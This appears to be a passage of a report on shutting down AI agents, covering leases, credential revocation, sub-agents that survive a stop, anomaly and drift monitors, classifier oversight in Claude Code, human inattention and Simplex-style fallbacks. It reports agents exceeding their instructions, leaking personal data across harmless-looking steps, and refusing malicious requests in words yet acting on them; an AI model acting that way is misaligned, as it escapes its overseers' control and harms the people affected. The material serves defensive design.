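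An agent's permissions can also give it indirect access to the switch. Tallam describes the confused deputy, a long-known security problem in which a program with more authority acts on a request from one with less. If the company's helpdesk software restarts servers for anyone who emails it, then an agent with a mailbox can in effect restart servers. The helpdesk software should refuse the request unless the sender has permission to restart the server directly.

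### Switches that act by default

All the cuts described so far work only if someone sends a command and a working connection carries it. Heartbeats and leases instead work like a dead man's switch, in which the agent loses its permission if a regular signal stops arriving.

A heartbeat is a short message that one program sends to another at regular intervals. Many companies have their servers send heartbeats to a monitor, which raises an alarm if they stop arriving but doesn't shut anything down. For a dead man's switch, the signal has to run the other way, from the controller to whatever enforces the stop. The safety kernel works this way. An agent it controls will not start if it can't reach the kernel, and it halts consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set time.

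For the invoice agent's permission to pay, a lease works as follows:

1. Issue: at 9:00, a controller outside the agent records at the gateway that the agent may pay until 9:05.
2. Renew: before 9:05, the controller checks that nobody has ordered a stop and that its other conditions hold, then moves the expiry time to 9:10.
3. Expire: if no renewal arrives, the permission ends at 9:05 without anyone sending a message.
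4. Refuse: at every payment call, the gateway compares the expiry time with its own clock and refuses the call if the time has passed.

The last step has to take place outside the agent, because if only the agent program checks the expiry time, the lease depends on that program working correctly. If the gateway's clock runs 20 seconds slow, the gateway will let through one extra payment.

The worst case is that the controller loses contact immediately after a renewal, when the whole lease still has to run. At the invoice agent's usual rate of three payments a minute, the figures are:

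| Length of lease | Further payments, at most | Value | Renewals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 | €6,000 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 3 | €1,200 | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 1 or 2 | €600 on average | 120 |

A computer can easily handle the number of renewals. However, a short lease can expire during a brief network fault. The table assumes one renewal per lease, but a well-designed controller renews halfway through to leave time for a retry. This doubles the number of renewals and ensures that a 30-second lease has at least 15 seconds left when a fault begins. A 20-second fault can therefore stop payments. A five-minute lease would have at least two and a half minutes left and would outlast the same fault.

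The delay caused by a false trip depends on how the system restarts. If the controller renews the lease as soon as contact returns, a five-second gap delays at most one payment. If someone takes ten minutes to reset the system by hand, 30 payments are late. The company can avoid most of that delay by treating a lost connection and a stop order differently. The controller may renew the lease automatically after a lost connection, but after a stop order it must refuse to renew until an authorised person lifts the order. It has to keep the order in permanent storage so that a restart doesn't erase it.

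A lease limits how long an agent can make payments, but not how much it can spend. The figures in the table hold only if the agent pays at its normal rate, and an agent that needs to be stopped may pay faster. If a fault turned all 60 of its calls each minute into payments, a five-minute lease would allow 300 payments, worth €120,000 at the average amount. The lease should therefore also cap the number and total value of payments, for example at 15 payments and €6,000, and end when the agent reaches either limit or the time runs out.

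Different permissions can have leases of different lengths. "Read" could last an hour, while "edit" deserves as short a lease as "pay".

An automatic renewal proves that the controller is running, but not that anyone is watching the agent. The train driver's pedal has the same weakness. A person asked to renew a 30-second lease would end up clicking without checking the agent. A better arrangement uses two leases. The controller renews the short one while its automatic checks pass, and a named person renews a longer one once or twice a day. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people can oversee the agent. They could enforce this by having the longer lease expire at half past five.

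The gateway can also fail or come under someone else's control, and it may then stop checking expiry times. A short-lived bank credential adds a second lease, which the bank enforces. Tallam mentions a credential format called the macaroon, which lets a holder add restrictions but lets nobody remove them. If the bank accepted macaroons, the gateway could take one valid for a day and pass on a version valid for five minutes.

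An operator who can reach the gateway should still cancel the lease at once instead of waiting for it to expire.

### Incomplete stops and their remedies

Payments can continue even after an operator triggers the cutoff correctly. Most such failures have ordinary causes that the company can prepare for.

Ending the invoice agent's process doesn't end a sub-agent on another server. The company can have the gateway assign a number to each job instead of relying on a list of sub-agents. A sub-agent gets access to tools only under the number of the agent that started it, and the gateway rejects calls without a number. Blocking one number then stops the agent and all its sub-agents, including any that nobody knew about. It also stops sub-agents that are already running, which Tallam's formula misses.

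A stopped process may also restart within seconds. Companies often run software that restarts any program that crashes, and that software can't distinguish an emergency stop from a crash. Recording the stop outside the process prevents this, if both the restarting software and the agent program check that record before starting. The safety kernel has a similar effect because an agent can't start without it, provided that the kernel itself keeps a record of the stop.

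Cached credentials are copies that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to log in for every call. Many services check only a credential's signature and expiry date, and don't confirm with the issuer that it is still valid. If the invoice agent holds a payment token that lasts an hour, revoking it at the issuer may have no effect until the hour is up. By then the agent could have made another 180 payments, worth €72,000. The NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials. Its earlier guidance, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also recommends revoking elevated access once a task is complete. For payments, the company can also have the service confirm the credential with the issuer on every call, which adds a short delay. Keeping the credential in the gateway avoids the problem on the agent's side.

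Stopping an agent does not stop the jobs it has already queued. Suppose the company's payment system collects instructions and sends them to the bank every half hour. By the end of a half hour, the queue holds 90 payments worth €36,000. They will go out on schedule even if the agent, its model and its network connection have all been shut off, because the payment system uses its own credential. The check on the agent's permission must therefore happen when a payment leaves the queue as well as when it enters. Each entry should carry the agent's identity so that the operator can hold that agent's payments and let other people's through. Holding the payments is better than deleting them, since most are probably genuine debts.

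The same agent may also be running somewhere else. Companies keep spare copies on other servers to handle busy periods or breakdowns, and a developer may have a test copy with real credentials on a laptop. Ending one process doesn't stop these other copies. Revoking the bank credential cuts off all the copies' access to the bank if they share it. If each copy has its own, the company needs to group them so that one command covers the group. Restricting the bank connection to the gateway also helps, because the laptop then can't pay anyone even with a valid credential.

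### Finding the agent and testing the stop

Commercial kill switches such as those from CrowdStrike and Straiker help only if the company knows which agent to stop. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, advises IT staff in the IT Brew article to list all their agents first, sort them into small groups and give each one an identity that they can revoke. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for finding agents, calls a universal switch nearly impossible to implement and recommends that companies concentrate on the agents they control. Both men have a commercial interest in their advice, but it can be hard to tell which agent is at fault. If the bank reports a strange payment and four agents share one login, the operator has to stop all four or guess. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to trace an agent's activity to its owner, for example through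 identifying information in its outgoing messages, so that the bank or a supplier knows whom to call.

A shorter list is easier to keep accurate. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, such as sending approved payments. If ordinary software sent the payments and the invoice agent only proposed them, the company could stop payments without interfering with the agent.

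An organisation can find out whether a stop is complete only by trying it. Homeland Security Newswire calls this a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access and is no longer doing anything. The drill should include agents working as a team, since testing one agent won't reveal the sub-agents. For the invoice agent, the company could use test suppliers and accounts, give the order in the middle of a payment run, and deliberately leave some payments in the queue. It should then check the bank and gateway records for activity rather than rely on the agent's report that it has stopped. The check has to last longer than the longest lease and the longest-lived token, and continue past the next scheduled payment run, because each of them can restart payments after several minutes without activity.

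## What sets the switch off, and whether it acts in time

A kill switch prevents a harm only if detecting the problem, deciding to intervene, transmitting the command and halting the agent together take less time than the harm does:

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(transmit) + T(halt) < T(harm)

Suppose the invoice agent starts sending every payment to a fraudster's account. The company needs two minutes to detect this, five to decide what to do and one to get the command to the gateway, which then blocks payments immediately. In those eight minutes the agent makes 24 payments worth €9,600. If software removes the agent's ability to pay ten seconds after detection, the agent makes six or seven payments, worth about €2,600. About €2,400 of that is sent before detection, so an even faster response would save at most about €200.

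A company can also use the condition to calculate how fast its response has to be. If it can bear a loss of €2,000 and the agent pays out €1,200 a minute, it has 100 seconds for all four stages. Throttling the agent to one payment a minute would extend that to five minutes, which is still too short for an eight-minute response.

A single large payment leaves perhaps a second, so the check has to come before the gateway passes the call on.

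Detection includes identifying the responsible agent. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga calls this the hard part in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### Fixed limits

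The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as a payment above €5,000 or a sixteenth payment within five minutes. Airlines use similar limits for landings. As IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* explains, a descending aircraft passes a series of "gates", where its speed, rate of descent, power settings and flight path must meet set criteria. If they don't, the crew must discontinue the approach, usually with a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and makes another approach.

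In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a separate classifier model checks risky tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that if the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions return to a person. If nobody is there to ask and the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process. In scheduled cloud runs, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a prompt waits until someone opens the session and answers.

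Fixed limits are fast and easy to test, but someone has to choose the number, and any limit misses harm that doesn't cross it. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers. One developer set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent because errors compound over many steps, and said that below that level the agent was harming the system. The developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether their controls worked.

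### Monitors that look for unusual behaviour

An anomaly monitor compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for it. Suppose a monitor counts the invoice agent's payments each minute. The average is three, but if payments come at random intervals, some minutes will contain more. The alarm level determines both how often the monitor is wrong and how long it takes to notice a fault that doubles the rate to six a minute. Treating the payments as random and independent (a Poisson distribution) gives these figures:

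| Alarm level | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to notice a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more payments in a minute | About 5 an hour | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 or more payments in a minute | About 1 every 15 hours | About 12 minutes |

The higher level almost eliminates false alarms, but the agent pays out about €28,800 before the alarm sounds, twice the normal amount for that period. Neither level detects fraud that leaves the rate unchanged. A monitor would have to check other signs to detect it, such as a change to a supplier's account number shortly before a payment.

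A language model can also judge each action by its content, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

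The check has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Similarly, an invoice agent told to "settle the account" might pay a disputed invoice that the manager never meant to include.

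### Drift across harmless-looking steps

Some harms come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. An agent asked to summarise customer feedback may read customer records, save them to a working file and email the file to the team, including personal details nobody needed. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this pattern safety drift and describe a monitor they built to predict it.

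The monitor records the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two values can only rise, because an agent can't undo reading a password. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading a password raises the level to elevated. If the agent then makes an irreversible network request, the level becomes violated and stays there.

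From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move between levels. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of rising to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7% a step. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore:

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

The chance of a violation within five steps is 46%. The model is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that the next level depends only on the present one and a run that reaches the violated level stays there. The monitor uses separate probabilities for four types of task. Before each action, it looks up the chance of a violation within a set number of steps and intervenes if that chance exceeds a threshold.

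Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 further runs in a simulated environment, 38 of which ended in a violation. It detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent steps raised detection slightly, to 57.9%, and false alarms to 47.1%. The sample was small. The monitor raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs, and the paper's confidence interval for that rate is 5% to 27%.

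Much of the monitor's accuracy may come from identifying the type of task. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication task and in 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 system-administration and debugging tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The monitor's advantage over such a rule is that it lets those tasks begin and intervenes later. The violation count may also be too high, since the monitor can't detect whether an agent removed the personal details before sending an email.

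For an agent that makes one call a second, a warning 3.7 steps in advance leaves less than four seconds, which is only enough time for an automatic response.

An agent can also start to drift after it has recognised a danger. In tests for *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), several models refused a malicious request in words but later took steps towards carrying it out, because the agent program didn't treat the refusal as final. The remedy is to make the refusal itself a trigger, so that the program ends the task or asks a person before continuing.

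### Why most alarms are false

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.5 ≈ 9%

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. At SafetyDrift's rate of 11.8%, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. False alarms seem a much smaller problem in SafetyDrift's test than they would be in ordinary use, because more than half of the test runs ended in a violation.

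Even a low rate of false alarms per action can stop an agent that acts often. The invoice agent makes 3,600 calls an hour. If a classifier checked them all and wrongly blocked 0.4%, it would block about 14 harmless calls an hour. Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks in a session would then stop the agent after about an hour and a half, even though nothing was wrong. The limit suits a programming session better than an agent that runs all day, which needs a limit on blocks per hour.

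The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. In auto mode, a blocked agent looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Anthropic says that even a 0.4% rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in long tasks if each one ended the session.

### How sure an operator needs to be

An operator who can estimate the probability p that an alarm is real can decide by comparing costs. Let C be the cost of a needless intervention and H the harm that a justified one averts. Intervening is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

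p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the rule to intervene if p exceeds C/(C + H). Suppose H is €10,000, a needless full stop costs €2,000 in late payments and staff time, and needlessly narrowing the agent's permissions costs €100.

| Intervention | C | H | Intervene if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | €2,000 | €10,000 | 17% |
| Narrowing | €100 | €10,000 | 1% |

When 9% of alarms are real, an alarm justifies narrowing but not a full stop. Over the 10,000 sessions, narrowing on every alarm would cost about €10,000 in false alarms and avert €95,000 of harm. Stopping the agent completely on every alarm would avert the same €95,000 but cost €200,000.

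These figures assume that both interventions avert the same harm. If the agent can still corrupt supplier records after losing "pay", narrowing might avert only €5,000. The threshold for narrowing would then rise to 2%, and above about 28% a full stop would be better, because the extra €5,000 it averts would outweigh its extra cost. H also shrinks with delay. If an alarm arrives when only €2,000 remains at risk, a full stop is justified only if the probability is above 50%.

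Dhodapkar and Pishori likewise treat the threshold as a policy choice and say that a medical agent should have a lower one than a coding assistant. In their tests, thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave a good balance of detection and false alarms. By the cost rule, however, a threshold of 0.4 is right only if a needless intervention is two-thirds as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent. A company that can narrow an agent's autonomy with little disruption should accept more false alarms and set a much lower threshold.

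The rule also requires a realistic estimate of p. A monitor's risk score can be treated as a probability only after someone has compared it with how often alarms at that score proved real.

### Why people don't press the button

People can recognise problems that nobody has written a rule for. A clerk may know that a supplier closed last month, even though its invoice passes every check. But people who watch a system that is nearly always right become bad at noticing when it is wrong.

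Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who ran Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

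Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Still, the company's usage data also suggest inattention. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they consider a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

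An attentive supervisor can still miss a problem. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers watched 36 people oversee agents whose work contained hidden defects. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone supervising the invoice agent might check that each payment matches its invoice and miss a false account number that appears on both.

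People may carry on even when the evidence is clear and a rule requires action. About 4% of aircraft approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Kevin Hiatt, then the foundation's president, said in AIN's *Study* (2013) that crews often continue because the pilot "has enough confidence in the airplane or the situation".

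Most of these landings presumably end safely, which would reinforce the habit. Low compliance may also mean that some of the criteria are too strict, and the foundation's project made recommendations for improving them. But IATA found that unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

A second person can help prompt a stop. The Flight Safety Foundation compared pilots who had abandoned a landing, known as a go-around, with pilots who had continued an unstable approach. The first group was four times as likely to report that a colleague on the flight deck typically prompted go-arounds. A company could similarly let a second employee call for a stop and promise not to blame anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

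### How often users interrupt agents

Programmers provide the best evidence of how people supervise agents in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. In another 45.7%, about ten times as many, they objected after the agent had finished, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure.

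Objecting after an agent has acted works for code, which a developer can inspect before using it, but a supervisor who objects to a payment afterwards has to recover the money. In the logs, agents worked for almost an hour between messages in one turn in a thousand, and they rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently from beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They may be giving up step-by-step approval and stepping in when something looks wrong, which is how a kill switch is supposed to work. The study doesn't establish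 how many of the interruptions were necessary, or how often users should have interrupted and didn't. It also concerns people who are at their computers and can read code, whereas an invoice agent that runs overnight has no such person watching it.

### Dividing the work between software and people

Software should intervene first wherever harm accumulates within seconds or minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every command.

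Automatic triggers can do much worse when instructions are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. The summary is a secondary source, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that most misses come from misjudging what the user agreed to. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

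The cost rule suggests that software should narrow the agent's permissions on weak evidence, and a person should then decide whether to restore them or order a full stop. For the invoice agent, the monitor removes the "pay" and "edit" permissions within ten seconds of an alarm and notifies a named employee, who can use knowledge that the monitor lacks. If she needs five minutes to investigate, 15 payments wait, but no further money is lost. If she doesn't answer, the restriction stays in place.

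The employee may begin to restore permissions without looking if one in every hundred sessions sets off a false alarm. The company can measure this as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a fake suspicious payment that the gateway will never send and recording whether she restores the "pay" permission and how long she takes.

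## Reaching a safe state: fallbacks, ordered shutdown and undoing

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can be more dangerous than letting it run. A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Perez calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators shut the plant down in an order engineers worked out beforehand.

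Several layers of protection support that sequence. Operators respond to alarms. If pressure or another measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves moves the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment deal with whatever the other layers miss. In many plants, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state, much as an expired lease ends the invoice agent's permission to pay. But the automatic layer runs on software, so attackers can target it. In 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

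A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. For the invoice agent, a safe state means that no unauthorised payment can still go out, that the company knows the status of every payment, and that someone is paying the suppliers whose invoices are due. Revoking a credential only partly meets the first condition.

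### When stopped cars block the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first requested confirmation that their choice was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

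*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws partly on Waymo's own disclosures, reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, but someone may have had to retrieve it in the remaining 64 or so. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals.

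One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. SFMTA cautions that the city didn't design its records to measure the effect of driverless cars, which is hard to separate from that of the blackout.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the streets, and reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

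Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted because of a "system malfunction". The police could not name an outside cause. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. No injuries were reported.

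Engineers can't define a safe state without considering the surroundings, because a car can safely stand still in a parking bay but not in the middle lane of a ring road. Asking a remote employee for confirmation works well when one car can't interpret a situation, but in a blackout like San Francisco's, hundreds of cars need the same employees. A company with several agents should likewise plan its fallback for all of them stopping at once.

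### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed method for handing a system over to a fallback. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved works.

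A company can safely use the fast program if it adds three protections. The program can rearrange the items but can't change, add or delete any. A simple check goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. A timer limits how long the program can run. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct.

Engineers can easily check whether a list is sorted, but they often can't tell whether a steering command is correct, so the Simplex architecture only tests whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. It combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between them. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is much more complex than its secondary software, which uses control laws from the older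 Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary software can keep it stable.

Simplex belongs to a family of methods called run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks an unverified controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

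Aviation also has a standard for this design, the standards body ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. An earlier title, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give in a paper on its revision, mentioned only unmanned aircraft.

### When to hand over

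A system can obey every safety rule now and still be certain to break one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to act while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe from then on.

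Let R be the set of recoverable states. Let Reach(x, T) be every state the system could get to from its present state x during the time T until the next check, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

If any reachable state lies outside R, the decision module hands over control immediately. A system that starts in R and follows this rule will still be in R at the next check, so the handover never comes too late.

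Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. The distance the car needs is:

- During the delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- While braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m
- Total: 50 m

The handover must therefore come at least 50 m before the obstacle. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks, so the module should hand over at any check that finds the car less than 52 m away. If the complex controller could also accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, that distance would rise to about 53 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common shortcut, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the length of a timestep.

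| Speed | Braking | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 105 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 0.5 s | 90 m |

A designer who doesn't know the state of the road has to assume it is slippery. On a dry road, the module would then hand over 40 m, or two seconds, earlier than necessary. Each early handover gives up the performance that justified the complex controller. To reduce this waste, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates recoverable regions for many conditions in advance and lets the decision module assemble the right one during operation. The design also keeps several simple controllers and can choose among them, for example to recover faster.

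The tests used two kinds of simulation and then a real robot following a path, with a machine-learning controller in charge. The system stayed safe despite injected faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. The worst case, about 150 times the average, is the figure that matters for safety, because a late decision lets the system travel further than the calculation assumed.

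The invoice agent's fallback also needs time to work. Suppose a clerk can process 20 invoices an hour by hand, while the agent pays 180. If 60 invoices are due today and the bank stops accepting payments at 4 p.m., the clerk has to take over by 1 p.m. or some suppliers will be paid late. Because an emergency can happen at any time, the company can have the agent pay each invoice a few days before it is due. The clerk then has time to deal with the most urgent ones whenever the switch is triggered.

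### What the fallback itself must satisfy

Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part. The simple part must run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to cover.

Protection from corruption is the easiest of these to overlook in an office, where a clerk may pay suppliers using records that the agent has altered. The clerk needs a copy of the supplier records that the agent can't edit, and needs to phone the supplier about any account number that has changed since the last confirmed copy.

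A shared computer creates the same dependence. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the decision module or the simple controller, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha mentions building the simple controller into a separate programmable chip as one remedy. For the invoice agent, a fallback program should run on a different server, and the clerk's instructions should also be kept outside the software that might fail.

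*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks rely on a mathematical model to predict where a command would take the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid if the real system differs significantly from its model.

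### Fallbacks for language models

One proposal would require AI services to have safe fallbacks, much as hospitals have to keep backup power. A provider with evidence that its strongest model was dangerous would send customers' requests to a weaker model that it trusts more. Where no model was suitable, the customer would return to a human procedure. The provider and its customers would have to choose and test these arrangements before an emergency. Without them, a provider whose customers run critical services would hesitate to shut anything down, because the shutdown could itself endanger lives.

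Companies can prepare without waiting for a law. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends that a company list the models in its important processes and the providers they depend on, and prepare a fallback for each process. Gary Barlet of Illumio advises having alternative models available. Guccione thinks smaller companies are most exposed, since many are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Both men work for security vendors. The article also cites a survey, written by security vendor staff, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent.

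A fallback model helps when a provider withdraws its service, but switching to one would undo a stop that the company itself had ordered. The agent program should therefore check for a stop order before it switches models.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses a fallback for individual requests. Perez explains that it is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers in front of it. If a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the classifiers divert it to a weaker model, while other requests go to the stronger one. In Simplex terms, the classifiers are the decision module and the weaker model is the simple controller.

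The resemblance is only partial, because the weaker model isn't verified as a simple controller is. It is safer mainly because it is less able to give dangerous help, which also makes it less useful to a hospital's security team with a legitimate question about the same software flaw. The design works only if the classifiers recognise a sensitive request, and the US government pointed to this weakness when it suspended access to the model that month.

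### Why open-ended work resists verification

A few numbers describe the state of a braking car, and engineers can use physics to predict what the brakes will do. A language model's work has no comparable description. Nobody can list every state an agent could reach with its next ten tool calls, so nobody can check whether all of them are recoverable. Safety also depends on how the reader understands the words, since the same sentence about a drug dose can help a nurse and harm a patient who misreads it.

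Doing nothing isn't a reliable fallback either. A refusal is harmless when someone wants a joke, but it can do harm when a pharmacy depends on the answer. Switching to a weaker model will usually produce an answer, but that model can make mistakes too, and hostile text in a document may mislead it as easily as it misled the stronger one.

The practical solution is to divide the work between ordinary software and the clerk, and to verify the software where possible. The software could take over some of the invoice agent's payments under fixed rules: pay only if the invoice matches a purchase order, the amount is under €1,000, and the supplier's account number has not changed for 90 days. Programmers can test those rules thoroughly and prove some properties, such as that no payment ever exceeds the limit. The clerk handles the rest. If half the invoices meet the rules, the clerk's share falls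 from 180 an hour to 90, which is still more than four people could process at 20 an hour each. The backlog has to wait, which is acceptable only if the company has left enough time before the invoices are due.

### Shutting an agent down in order

Once the fallback is ready, the company can shut the agent down in four steps:

1. Stop new work. The gateway refuses new payments and edits from the agent and all its sub-agents.
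2. Settle queued work. Someone decides whether each waiting item should finish, wait or be cancelled.
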